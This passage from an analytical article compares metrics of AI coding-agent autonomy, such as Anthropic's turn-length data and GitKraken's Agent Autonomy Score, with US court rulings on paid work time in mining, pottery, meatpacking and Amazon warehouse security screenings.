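Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a 99.9th percentile turn length of 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. It uses spring 2026 data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. It defines a turn as a stretch of agent activity between human interactions, including idle gaps. It also adds one minute to every turn, so its median of one minute is the lowest value possible. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked on something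 every ten minutes and produced nothing. Some of the difference from Anthropic's figure may therefore come from the definition or the mix of customers.

Software can also start turns, because the logs label some automatic reminders and scheduled messages as coming from the user. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people had written only 74.8% of the "user" messages in its Claude Code sessions and 30.8% of those in its sessions with OpenClaw, another agent. Counting a new turn at every "user" message would therefore split long stretches of independent work into short ones. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found the opposite problem in Codex, which, in the mode the study used, logged exactly one completed turn per session however much work it did. The study therefore stopped using turns to compare products and used tool calls, elapsed time and the amount of text the agents produced.

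### Whole sessions and separate tool calls

The second source for Anthropic's February study was the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. Thousands of customers send requests through the API, but Anthropic can't reliably link those requests into sessions. It therefore sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude assess each one, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

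About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

The share of calls with human involvement can be very different from the share of tasks. Suppose an agent does nine supervised tasks with 10 calls each and one unsupervised task with 210 calls. A person is involved in 90% of the tasks but only 30% of the calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to work that needs many calls. Manual checks also showed that Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its 73% estimate as an upper bound. But customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see, and that would make the true figure higher.

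The API data are good evidence about which kinds of action agents take and how risky each looks, but they can't show how long an agent ran or whether a series of harmless-looking calls added up to something serious. The Claude Code data show both, though only for one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

Data on whole sessions also show changes in supervision that can't be seen from turn length alone. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. An interruption ends a turn, so this supervision shortens turns even when the agent has more freedom within them.

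### Forty-two minutes and five hours

Anthropic compared its results with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes at the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need for the task and Anthropic's is the time the agent worked in a single turn.

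| | About 42 minutes | Nearly five hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose time | The agent's | A person's, for the same task |
| Setting | Real use, with questions and interruptions | Test tasks with no human interaction |
| Statistic | The length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | The task length at which the model succeeds half the time |
| Model | Whichever models people were using | Claude Opus 4.5 |

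If an agent takes 20 minutes to complete a task that would take a person five hours, it adds a 20-minute turn to Anthropic's data. An agent that waited three hours for a build would add a three-hour turn, even if a person could have done the work in minutes.

Anthropic explains most of this, and writes in a footnote that it does not try to reason across the two metrics. But in the main text it concludes that the two together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours does not support that conclusion. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, a five-hour task would take it about 43 minutes, and the two figures would be consistent with people giving Claude all the latitude it can handle.

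The conclusion may still be right. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is better evidence that the agent could handle more independence, though it comes from people who know the product unusually well.

Both figures are from early 2026 and don't establish limits on current agents. Anthropic has since described Claude working largely autonomously for 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

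### GitKraken's ten-tool threshold

A threshold can also be a number of tools. The *Agent Autonomy Score* from GitKraken, a company that makes software for developers, rates developers from 0 to 100 on how much they run AI through long, tool-using sessions. GitKraken defines a session as agentic only if it involves at least 10 distinct tools, such as those for reading files, editing files or searching the web. Tool activity in other sessions adds nothing to the score.

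The summary at the top of the same page instead describes these as sessions with "10+ tool calls", which is much easier to meet. An agent that reads, edits and tests code 200 times may use only three distinct tools. In Zhu and colleagues' data, three tools made up over 80% of Claude Code's calls, while the median session had 25 calls. More than half of those sessions would reach 10 calls, but probably far fewer would reach 10 distinct tools. The meaning of the score therefore depends on which count the software uses.

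Only Claude Code and Codex count towards the score. GitKraken leaves out Cursor, another coding tool, because Cursor's data don't show each session's tool calls in a form GitKraken can score. Under the published formula, a developer who works only in Cursor would get zero, however independently the agent works. In its scoring guide, GitKraken describes a score below 25 as using AI mostly for questions and answers, which could be quite wrong for that developer.

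The formula also compares each developer with colleagues:

score = min(developer's activity / company's 90th percentile, 1) × 100 × 0.75

Activity is based on the number of tool results in agentic sessions. With the default factor of 0.75, which companies can change, a developer with an activity of 300 scores about 56 in a company whose 90th percentile is 400. If colleagues become more active and the 90th percentile rises to 600, the developer's score falls to about 38, even though their own activity hasn't changed.

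Such a threshold takes little effort to apply and holds everyone to the same test. Products log tool calls automatically, so nobody has to read private prompts or judge whether a task was difficult. GitKraken says it chose 10 because the distribution of sessions bends there, and it calls the threshold a heuristic. It warns that a developer who runs nine-tool sessions all day will score lower than one who occasionally runs a ten-tool session, and that a session with 50 tools may achieve nothing.

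A score's validity depends on how people use it, so this one can be adequate for a narrow purpose. A manager could use it to see which developers in one company, over one period, run the most tool-heavy sessions in Claude Code and Codex. The manager couldn't use it to compare them with Cursor users or with another company, and a fall in one person's score doesn't show that they have become less willing to delegate. Anthropic's turn lengths are also easy to collect, with one definition for millions of interactions. They support the claim that the longest uninterrupted runs in interactive Claude Code sessions grew longer in late 2025. But they don't measure how much work agents did without people, because parallel and non-interactive work could grow several times over without making any turn longer.

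## Walking time and protective gear: Mt. Clemens Pottery and Tyson Foods

Employers also have to decide when to start and stop the clock, and their choice affects what they pay. The main US law on this is the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. It sets a minimum wage and requires employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate for hours beyond a weekly limit, which has been 40 since October 1940. It also requires them to record the hours people work. But it doesn't define "work", so the courts had to decide which minutes count.

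The U.S. Supreme Court gave the word "work" a broad meaning in *Tennessee Coal, Iron & Railroad Co. v. Muscoda Local No. 123* (1944). Three companies ran 12 iron ore mines in Alabama and wanted to pay miners only for their time at the working face, where they drilled and loaded the ore. To reach it, the miners rode between 3,000 and 12,000 feet down a shaft, often packed into ore cars, and then walked up to two miles in the dark. Their unions wanted "portal to portal" pay, which starts and ends at the mine entrance. The companies owed overtime only if the travel counted as work, which would put the miners over the weekly limit.

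The Court counted the travel as work. It defined "work" as physical or mental exertion, burdensome or not, that the employer controls or requires and that is primarily for the benefit of the employer's business. The companies argued that mines had always paid only for time at the working face, but the Court held that custom could not override the statute. A year later, in *Jewell Ridge*, the Court applied the same definition to coal mines, although the trial court had found conditions there less painful.

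### The pottery's quarter-hour formula

The definition soon reached ordinary factories through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946). The company employed about 1,200 people in a Michigan plant a quarter of a mile long. Workers could punch in during the 14 minutes before a shift, and they had another 14 minutes afterwards to leave. The company paid them from the first quarter hour after they punched in to the last quarter hour before they punched out. The opinion gives an example of a day on which this formula left out as much as it could:

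| Time on the card | Paid time | Minutes left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In at 6:46 | Starts at 7:00 | 14 |
| Out at 12:14 | Ends at 12:00 | 14 |
| In at 12:46 | Starts at 1:00 | 14 |
| Out at 4:14 | Ends at 4:00 | 14 |
| Total | 8 hours | 56 |

Seven workers and their union sued for all 56 minutes. The Court refused, because nobody had to arrive 14 minutes early and some people came in at one minute to seven. About 200 workers shared each clock, and only 25 could punch in per minute, so the first person in line punched in at least eight minutes before the last. Paying by the clock would have paid people more for being earlier in line, a clear case of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

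But the Court also found the company's formula too narrow. After punching in, workers had to walk to their benches, which took an estimated 2 to 12 minutes a day, and then do small jobs such as putting on aprons, greasing their arms and sharpening tools. The Court held that both were work. It counted only the time needed to walk the most direct route at an ordinary pace, since many workers stopped on the way for their own reasons. It also let the trial court apply the de minimis rule, which lets employers ignore a few seconds or minutes of working time.

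### How to prove hours that nobody recorded

The company had not recorded how long the walking and preparation took. A special master, whom the trial court had appointed to hear the evidence, therefore refused to award any pay for the preparation. The court of appeals agreed that an estimated average of the overtime was not good enough. The Supreme Court thought this standard would reward employers for keeping poor records, and replaced it with a procedure that shifts the burden of proof:

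1. The workers prove that they did some work for which the employer did not properly pay them.
2. They produce enough evidence for a reasonable inference about how much they did. It doesn't have to be exact.
3. The employer can then produce evidence of the precise amount, or show that the inference is unreasonable.
4. If the employer does neither, the court may award damages that are only approximate.

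If the employer has kept accurate records, the workers can ask for them. The procedure applies when the records are inadequate, even if the employer honestly believed that the missing time was not work. The Court reasoned that the law makes employers responsible for keeping records, and that they are in the best position to know how much work people did.

*Mt. Clemens* lets workers fill the gap in the records with a rough estimate, and the employer bears the risk that the estimate is inaccurate. This gives employers a reason to measure the time themselves.

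Justice Burton, joined by Justice Frankfurter, dissented. Burton argued that workers know better than their employer when they put on an apron, and that recording this time would be futile when it might not average even five to ten minutes a day. He said employers and unions could allow for it in the rate of pay. His argument about who knows the time is reasonable for aprons but much weaker for the walk, since a company can time the route once and use the result for everyone at the same bench.

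### The walk, measured

The case then went back to the trial judge to calculate the walking and preparation time. Picard (1947), in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.*, complained that both sides had since changed their accounts. In 1943, the company wanted to explain why people arrived so early, and one of its witnesses said that walking 400 feet took six minutes. The workers wanted to show that they started making pottery early, so they said the walk and the preparation took no more than two minutes. Once the walk itself could count as paid time, the company gave shorter estimates and the workers gave longer ones. One worker now claimed to walk at 46 feet a minute, about half a mile an hour.

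Picard settled on a walking speed of 250 or 275 feet a minute, depending on the clock, and used the halfway distance to each department. The walk came to between 0.9 and 3.1 minutes each way. Picard found that workers in most departments didn't have to do any preparation before starting. Among the exceptions, the slip house took the most time. Men there had to change clothes, and Picard allowed them five minutes for it. Adding two walks of 2.36 minutes brought the total to 9.72 minutes a day.

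Picard held that all of it was de minimis, so the workers received nothing. He also left out walking to and from lunch, which he considered to be for the workers' own convenience. Those trips would have brought the longest daily walk to 12.4 minutes (four trips of 3.1 minutes), although no plaintiff worked in the department with that walk.

The workers had originally complained that they were making pottery before seven o'clock without pay. Picard still believed them, but the master had found otherwise, and the higher courts had ruled that finding binding. The burden-shifting rule could not help them, because it applies only after workers have proved that they did some unpaid work.

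### Congress narrows paid time

The *Mt. Clemens* decision led unions and employees to file more than 1,500 lawsuits seeking nearly $6 billion within six months, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk* (2014), a later case about security screenings. Congress responded in May 1947 with the Portal-to-Portal Act. In the Act's findings, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, Congress warned of "wholly unexpected liabilities, immense in amount and retroactive in operation". It feared that these would ruin many employers and give workers windfalls for activities they had never expected to be paid for. It also worried that federal finances would suffer, because employers might claim tax refunds and the cost of war contracts might rise.

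For work done before the Act, Congress barred claims unless a contract or custom at the workplace had made the activity payable. For later work, it exempted two kinds of activity, again unless a contract or custom covers them:

- walking, riding or travelling to and from the place where employees perform their principal activity, which is the work they are employed to do
- activities that are "preliminary" or "postliminary" to it, meaning that they come before or after it

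Both exemptions apply only before the day's first principal activity or after its last, so a walk between two benches in the middle of a shift still counts. Courts also treat a task as a principal activity if it is "integral and indispensable" to the main work. If putting on protective gear meets that test, it starts the paid day, and the walk from the locker room to the production line counts as well. Someone who has only punched a clock can go unpaid for the same walk.

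The plaintiffs asked for the $6 billion, which included damages on top of back pay, and it is a poor guide to what courts would have awarded. The workers whose case had prompted the lawsuits got nothing. Still, other employers could not count on a judge like Picard, so their fear of retroactive liability was understandable. Picard noted that a government representative had checked and approved the pottery's method in 1939.

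That fear is a better argument for barring old claims than for exempting future ones, because an employer who knows the rule can plan for it. The case for the future exemptions depends more on arguments like Burton's, that wage rates can allow for such activities and that recording them is more trouble than it is worth.

Congress did not change the Court's broad definition of "work", so walking to a bench can still count as work, but the employer usually doesn't have to pay for it. The Act also left the burden-shifting procedure in place, and workers continued to use it for unrecorded time that employers still had to pay for by law.

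### Gang time at Tyson Foods

The best-known modern use of that procedure was in a case about a Tyson Foods pork plant in Storm Lake, Iowa. Tyson paid its production workers by "gang time", which began when the first hog of the day reached a worker's station and ended when the last one left. It also required them to put on all their protective and sanitary gear before starting on the line. Most workers put the gear on in locker rooms and then walked to their stations, all before gang time began.

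Tyson paid for some of this time with a fixed allowance called K-code time. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2015), which took the workers' side, describes the allowance. Until 2007, every production worker received four minutes a day for gear that protects against knife cuts. From 2007, workers who used knives received four to eight minutes, which also covered some walking, and the others received nothing. Tyson never recorded how long any of these activities took. The allowance came from a settlement between the Department of Labor and the plant's previous owner, but in 2001 the department said that meatpacking companies had to record the actual time.

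The workers sued under the federal Act and an Iowa wage law. Tyson had no records of how long they spent putting on and removing gear and doing related tasks, so the workers' first expert, Kenneth Mericle, estimated the time from 744 filmed observations. His averages were 18 minutes a day for the processing floor and 21.25 minutes for the slaughter floor.

Eighteen minutes is less than 4% of an eight-hour shift, but in weeks when gang time alone filled 40 hours, every extra minute was overtime. Over five shifts, the 18 minutes add up to 90 minutes, which at time and a half is worth two and a quarter hours of ordinary pay before subtracting any K-code time.

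### From a sample to unpaid overtime

A second expert, Liesl Fox, added Mericle's averages to each worker's recorded gang time, as the law firm Orrick's *Supreme Court Affirms Class Certification and Judgment Predicated upon Representative Evidence* describes. Leaving K-code payments aside, the calculation for one week was roughly:

overtime = gang time + (shifts × average minutes per shift) − 40 hours, or zero if the result is negative

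The table applies this to hypothetical processing workers with five shifts a week. The last column shows the result if the true average is only 10 minutes.

| Recorded gang time | Overtime at 18 minutes a day | Overtime at 10 minutes a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 hours | None | None |
| 39 hours | 30 minutes | None |
| 39.5 hours | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 40 hours | 90 minutes | 50 minutes |

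For the person with 39 hours, the estimate decides whether Tyson owes any overtime. Tyson argued that workers could use the *Mt. Clemens* procedure to estimate damages, but not to establish that the company had broken the law. On that view, each worker would have had to prove individually that they had done some unpaid overtime.

### Averages and individual workers

Tyson mainly objected that an average hides the differences between workers. Workers wore different combinations of gear, and some filmed times were far from the average. Tyson asked the Supreme Court whether a court may use statistics that "presume all class members are identical to the average observed in a sample", as quoted in RILA's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, a page from a retail trade association.

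The objection is correct about individuals. Suppose two people each have 39 hours of gang time over five shifts, and one needs 6 minutes a day for the gear while the other needs 30. The first worked 39.5 hours, with no overtime, and the second worked 41.5 hours, with 90 minutes of overtime. If the expert uses the average of 18 minutes for both, each appears to have 30 minutes of overtime, so the faster worker is paid for overtime they didn't work and the slower one loses pay for an hour of overtime.

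The average doesn't necessarily favour the workers as a group, though. In this example it gives a total of 60 minutes of overtime, when the true figure is 90. Time below the 40-hour limit adds nothing to overtime, so the faster worker's short week doesn't cancel out the slower worker's long one. If everyone had already passed 40 hours and the sample was representative, the errors would cancel out in the total.

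Whether Mericle's sample was representative matters more than its size. If he had mostly filmed people in heavy gear, more filming of the same people would not have helped. The Department of Justice contrasted the study with an earlier case in which plaintiffs wanted to use 42 hand-picked employees to represent more than 2,000 people who worked widely varying hours in different places. At Storm Lake, everyone worked in one plant, and many rotated between jobs that needed different gear. Mericle said most observations clustered around the averages, and the jury could check this against the full list. Tyson could have commissioned its own study with finer categories, but it offered no competing estimate. For years it had also paid every production worker for the same four minutes, which makes its objection to a uniform figure less convincing.

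The Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for the workers in March 2016. According to Justia's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court reasoned that each worker could have used Mericle's sample to establish liability in an individual lawsuit, so the workers could also use it when suing as a group. This reasoning answers the complaint that a class action made the case easier to prove, but it doesn't show that the average was accurate for any particular person, because someone who sued alone would have relied on the same 18 minutes. The Court declined to set a general rule about statistical evidence, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Whether a sample is acceptable depends on the type of claim and what the sample is meant to prove.

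How much the differences matter also depends on whether the law measures reasonable time or actual time. A *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), asking the Supreme Court to hear another case about such activities, counted three federal appeals courts that use the time a task reasonably takes and four that use the time it actually took. An average from a good sample is direct evidence of a reasonable time but only an estimate of one person's actual time, so Tyson's objection is stronger under the second standard. In *Mt. Clemens*, the Court used something close to the first standard for walking, since it allowed only the time needed for the shortest route at an ordinary pace.

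### A claim for $6.7 million and an award of $2.9 million

The plaintiffs' calculations came to about $6.7 million, but the jury awarded about $2.9 million, or 43% of that. Split evenly among the 3,344 members of the Iowa class, the award would be about $870 each. The jury found that time spent putting on and removing gear before and after a shift was payable and not de minimis, but it rejected the claim for doing so during meal breaks, which may explain part of the gap. The jury may also have thought Mericle's averages were too high.

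Nobody can work backwards from the award to a number of minutes. If every worker had already passed 40 hours and received four minutes of K-code time, 43% of the claim for the processing floor would imply about 10 minutes a day instead of 18:

4 + 0.43 × (18 − 4) ≈ 10

But the jury could equally have accepted 18 minutes for one department and much less for another. Because of the 40-hour limit, a lower average also removes some people's overtime altogether, as it did for the hypothetical worker with 39 hours.

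This made the money hard to divide. On the plaintiffs' own evidence, about 200 class members had never worked more than 40 hours in a week and were owed no overtime. If the jury accepted fewer minutes than the experts did, the number owed nothing was probably higher. Chief Justice Roberts, who agreed with the ruling, wrote separately that there was no way to tell which workers had failed to reach 40 hours. He added that it "remains to be seen whether the jury verdict can stand", as quoted in Resourceful Finance Pro's *Supreme Court OT case ruling comes at a bad time for employers*. The appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings in May 2016.

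To avoid this difficulty, the plaintiffs had proposed that the jury first decide which activities were payable and how many minutes they took. The experts could then have calculated each person's back pay from the time sheets. Tyson opposed the plan and asked for a single sum for the whole class.

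## Security screenings at Amazon warehouses

The workers at Tyson Foods could argue that they needed protective gear to do their jobs. It is harder for warehouse workers to argue this about anti-theft screenings at the exit, which they go through after they finish work and clock out. In 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law does not require employers to pay for time spent in these screenings, but Connecticut's highest court ruled in 2026 that state law does.

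### Twenty-five minutes in Nevada

Integrity Staffing Solutions supplied workers to Amazon warehouses in Nevada, where they took products off shelves and packed them. Before going home, they had to remove wallets, keys and belts and walk through metal detectors. Two former employees, Jesse Busk and Laurie Castro, sued in 2010 to be paid for this time, which they said was roughly 25 minutes a day, including the wait. They said the company could have cut it to almost nothing by adding screeners or staggering the ends of shifts. They also argued that the checks existed to prevent theft and so benefited only the employer and its customers.

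The trial court dismissed the federal claim without testing the 25 minutes, so the figure is only what the workers alleged.

Under the Portal-to-Portal Act, employers don't have to pay for activities before or after the main work unless they are "integral and indispensable" to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Nevada, interpreted this broadly to include any activity that is necessary to the main work and benefits the employer. Integrity Staffing required the screenings to prevent theft, and the Ninth Circuit thought they met both conditions.

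The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk*. It relied on earlier cases, including *Steiner v. Mitchell* (1956), in which a battery plant that used toxic chemicals had to pay workers for time spent showering and changing clothes. But in a later case about a poultry plant, the Court considered waiting to put on protective gear "two steps removed" from production and held that employers need not pay for it. In *Busk*, the Court defined an activity as integral and indispensable if it is an intrinsic element of the main work and employees cannot do that work without it.

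The screenings failed this test because Integrity Staffing hired the workers to fetch and pack products, and they could have done that just as well without being screened. The test depends on how an activity relates to a particular person's job. The guard at the metal detector is working during the same minutes, because the guard's job is to screen people. The packers would normally be paid for a search in the middle of their shift too, since the exemption does not apply during a shift.

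The Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's test because that test would bring back the claims Congress meant to stop, such as the one over walking time in *Mt. Clemens*. This is a strong argument about what the Act means, but it doesn't show that leaving screening time unpaid is good policy.

The Court also rejected the argument that the wait should be paid because Integrity Staffing could have shortened it. It reasoned that the length of an activity does not change its relationship to the job, and told the workers to raise the matter "at the bargaining table". The Act does allow a contract to make such time payable. But under the ruling, a company that employs fewer screeners saves on wages and pays nothing for the extra time workers spend in the queue, so workers without a union may have little to bargain with.

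### What "indispensable" means

Read literally, the Court's definition would exclude some activities it had already accepted, because people can make batteries without protective gear and butchers can cut meat with blunt knives. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Kagan, agreed with the result but wrote separately to address this problem. She considered an activity indispensable if skipping it would make someone less able to do the main work safely and effectively. Putting on protective gear and sharpening knives meet that test, but a packer who skips the exit screening works just as safely and effectively. She also regarded the screenings as part of leaving the building, much like queueing to clock out.

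Sotomayor's reading makes better sense of the earlier cases, but it doesn't fit easily with a 1951 Department of Labor letter that both opinions relied on. The letter concerned a rocket-powder plant that searched workers for matches and lighters before their shifts and for stolen goods afterwards. The department said neither search was paid time, even though keeping matches out of such a plant clearly makes the work safer. Her second point may explain the result, since the search was part of entering the plant, but then safety alone can't decide whether an activity is paid.

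### Connecticut counts required time on the premises

Connecticut's definition of "hours worked" includes all time an employer requires an employee to be on its premises, apart from most meal breaks. The statute expressly includes waiting time when "no work is provided by the employer".

Three former workers at Amazon warehouses in Windsor and North Haven sued under this law. From April 2018 until the pandemic in March 2020, Amazon made everyone clock out inside the building and then pass through a metal detector to leave. A federal trial judge ruled for Amazon, assuming that "work" meant the same thing in Connecticut law as in federal law. The federal appeals court thought the question was unsettled and referred it to the state's highest court.

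All seven justices of the Connecticut Supreme Court sided with the workers in *Del Rio v. Amazon.com Services, Inc.* (2026). Amazon argued that the law was ambiguous because it never defines "work". The court found the meaning of "work" irrelevant because the statute defines the whole phrase "hours worked" and includes time when people do no work at all. The screening time was payable because Amazon required the workers to undergo the screenings on its premises, which it did not dispute.

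Amazon then asked for a de minimis exception. The court found no such exception in Connecticut's statutes, regulations or case law, and noted that the state had not adopted the federal de minimis regulation in more than 60 years. Amazon pointed out that Connecticut tells employers to round working time to the nearest 15 minutes. The court answered that rounding goes both up and down, so it should lead to full pay over time, whereas a de minimis rule lets the employer keep the small amounts.

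That distinction works only if the errors balance. If a shift ends at 5:00 and the screening always ends at 5:03, rounding to the nearest quarter hour would remove three minutes every day and never add any back. The court's explanation of rounding suggests this would be improper, but the court did not have to decide the point.

### How long the screenings took

The Connecticut workers seem to have lost much less time than the Nevada workers claimed. The Connecticut Supreme Court described three ways out. People with nothing to declare could walk through an express lane without slowing down, people with keys or coins put them in a basket, and people with bags used an X-ray machine. Video from one warehouse indicated that even the X-ray process took ten seconds on average, though it is unclear from the opinion whether that includes the queue. One plaintiff said screening usually took three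 minutes or less and had once taken about 20. Another had never spent more than ten minutes in screening.

A similar lawsuit in Maryland provides better data. Estefany Martinez had worked as a packer at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, and the complaint alleged that screenings took between 3 and 15 minutes a shift, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *Maryland Joins With Other States Precluding Employees From Seeking Damages* (2025). Amazon recorded when people clocked out and when they swiped their badges at the exit. *Estefany Martinez v. Amazon.com Services LLC* (Biran, 2025), the opinion of Maryland's highest court, describes what Amazon's expert found for 68 of Martinez's shifts.

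| Time from clocking out to leaving | Shifts |
| --- | --- |
| 3 minutes or less | 20 |
| 3 to 5 minutes | 28 |
| 5 to 8 minutes | 11 |
| 15 minutes or more | 6 |
| Not in the breakdown | 3 |

These times are upper bounds on the screening because they also include walking to the exit and anything else Martinez did on the way, such as using the toilet or visiting a break room. Her own expert, Liesl Fox, who had also calculated the overtime in the Tyson case, added up the time between the end of Martinez's paid time and her exit. The total was 9.61 hours over about six months, worth $161.65. That averages about 8.5 minutes per shift over 68 shifts, although 48 of the shifts in the table were at five minutes or less. A few very long gaps could explain the difference, or the two experts may have measured from different starting points.

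Amazon argued that the data undercut any claim of delays. On the 20 occasions when Martinez took more than five minutes to leave, Amazon's expert found at least 214 instances in which a colleague clocked out at the same clock within a minute of her and left within three minutes. But Martinez usually carried a backpack, and she said that about 20 people were sometimes ahead of her in the bag lane. If the faster colleagues had no bags, the comparison shows only that the other lanes were quick. To rule out delays in the bag lane, Amazon would have needed to compare her with other people who used it.

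### The case for not paying

Five business groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported Amazon in Connecticut. In the National Retail Federation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), they argue mainly that the longer checks were voluntary. Nobody needed a bag to do the job, and Amazon provided lockers outside the screening area. The groups compare a worker who brings a bag to one who chooses to live far from work and isn't paid for the longer commute. They expect that employers would ban personal belongings if they had to pay workers for bag checks.

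This argument is reasonable for the extra minutes that a bag adds, and the Connecticut court left that question open because it depended on disputed facts. The argument does not cover the metal detector, which everyone had to pass through. Amazon may have gained nothing from letting people bring belongings to work, as the groups also say, but searching those belongings protected it against theft.

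The groups' other main objection is that employers can't sensibly track such short periods. They argue that it is unclear whether the screening starts in the queue or at the detector, and that the same logic might require pay for the seconds it takes to unlock a door or swipe a badge. The court answered that Amazon could put its time clocks on the far side of the screening area. Nobody would then have to decide where the queue began. The Maryland data make this answer more convincing, because Amazon was already recording when each person left the building.

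However, an exit clock would sometimes count time that the employer did not require, such as ten minutes a worker spends chatting with a friend before clocking out. Amazon worried that workers would take long routes or wait for elevators to increase their pay. The court replied that employers can still regulate conduct on their premises. That is true, but supervising people on their way out costs money.

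The National Retail Federation and its allies also warned the court against basing a rule for every employer on what Amazon can afford. Screenings are a weak example for small firms, since few of them run metal detectors, but most have a front door and many have badge readers. The ruling covers all required time on the premises, with no exception for a few seconds, so the groups' concern about time spent at doors and badge readers is fair. They say such uncertainty pushes employers into expensive settlements, but they give no examples.

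### Changes in Connecticut and other states

Connecticut's legislature has since written the result into its wage law. Senate Bill 345, introduced in February 2026, would have added employer-required security screenings to the definition of hours worked. In *March 3, 2026 Labor and Public Employees Committee, SB 345*, Bartolomeo (2026), the state's labor commissioner, told legislators that the change was unnecessary for enforcement because the labor department had always treated this time as payable and *Del Rio* had confirmed its position.

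The bill's last recorded step was a favorable report on April 2, according to LegiPlex's *Connecticut 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026). But the legislature put a screening provision into Public Act 26-68, a 745-page budget law, according to Pullman & Comley's *The 2026 Session of the Connecticut General Assembly* (2026). The governor signed the law on May 26, and the provision took effect on October 1. An earlier attempt, a 2024 bill, passed the state Senate but got no further than the House calendar, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Pre and Post Shift Hours* (2024).

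The law firm Vorys notes that many states have wage laws that reject the federal exclusion. California's highest court ruled for workers over exit searches at Apple stores in 2020, and Pennsylvania's did the same over exit searches at an Amazon warehouse in 2021. The Illinois Supreme Court followed in March 2026 with *Johnson v. Amazon.com Services, LLC*, a case about pre-shift health checks during the pandemic, which workers said took 10 to 15 minutes on average. The court held that Illinois had not adopted the federal exclusion for preliminary and postliminary activities, and that the state's definition of hours worked, like Connecticut's, covers all required time on the premises. It did not consider whether employers could disregard very short periods.

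Maryland's law also covers time when an employer requires people to be on its premises. But in the Martinez case, the state's highest court ruled 5–2 that the de minimis rule applies under that law, so workers can still lose if a court considers the time too short to matter.

Nevada departed from the federal rule only briefly. In October 2025, the Nevada Supreme Court held in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Malloy* that the state had not adopted the federal exceptions. Less than three weeks later, the legislature passed a bill adopting them. The Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce and the Nevada Resort Association presented the bill, and several unions opposed it, according to Kamer Zucker Abbott's *Nevada Legislature Adopts Federal Exceptions To "Work Time"* (2025). Grandgenett, Thompson and Clark report in *Nevada Clarifies Portal-to-Portal Act Application* that the governor signed it on November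 20. The law is retroactive and expires in October 2029.

After losing in the U.S. Supreme Court, the Nevada warehouse workers had meanwhile made new claims under Nevada and Arizona law, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky. That court dismissed the Nevada claims, but an appeals court revived them, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. Federal law therefore did not require pay for the alleged 25 minutes, but whether state law did was still in dispute.

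### The same check under different rules

The table compares how the rules treat a 25-minute screening, as the Nevada workers alleged, and a ten-second one, as in the Connecticut video. It assumes that the screening is compulsory and comes after the day's last task, and that no contract or custom makes it payable.

| Rule | What decides whether the time counts | 25 minutes | Ten seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
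| Federal law after *Busk* | Whether the activity is intrinsic to the job and the job depends on it | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| The Ninth Circuit's rejected test | Whether the activity is necessary to the work and benefits the employer | Paid | Paid, unless de minimis |
| Connecticut | Whether the employer requires the person to be on its premises | Paid | Paid, subject to rounding |
| Maryland | The same as Connecticut, with a de minimis rule | Probably paid | Probably unpaid |

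At 25 minutes a day, someone who works five shifts a week spends 125 minutes a week on screenings. If the person has already worked 40 hours, overtime pay for that time would equal a little over three hours of ordinary wages. On an eight-hour shift, the federal rule covers 480 of the 505 minutes that the employer requires, or about 95%. Leaving out the other 5% is an undercount if "work" means time that the employer controls, but not if it means time that contributes to the job.

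The federal rule leaves out time that people can't use for themselves, no matter how long it lasts. It is easy to apply to screenings because, after *Busk*, nobody has to time them. Other activities can take years of litigation because a court has to decide what each job consists of and which tasks it depends on, as courts did for showers at the battery plant and waiting for gear at the poultry plant.

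Under Connecticut's rule, nobody has to decide whether a screening contributes to packing boxes. The rule also gives the employer a reason to shorten the queue, which seems fair because only the employer can hire more screeners or stagger the shifts. It does require an accurate record of when people leave, and it leads to some arguments about whether they had to be there. A test based only on the premises could also miss a compulsory queue on the pavement outside, although Connecticut separately counts time when people are on duty or at a prescribed workplace.

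The argument about bags could still greatly reduce what the Connecticut workers receive. The statute covers time that the employer "required", and the 2026 amendment covers screenings that an employer requires. A court could decide that Amazon required only the walk through the metal detector and that people chose the extra time by bringing bags. The payable time in the express lane would then be a few seconds, and most workers at those two warehouses would earn almost the same under Connecticut's rule as under the federal one.

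## Computer start-up and offline work that the time clock does not record

Connecticut's highest court told Amazon it could move its time clocks to the far side of the security screening. That is harder when the clock is a program, because it can't record anything until somebody starts the computer it runs on. Customer Connexx used such a clock at its Las Vegas call centre, which handled customer service and scheduling for an appliance recycling business.

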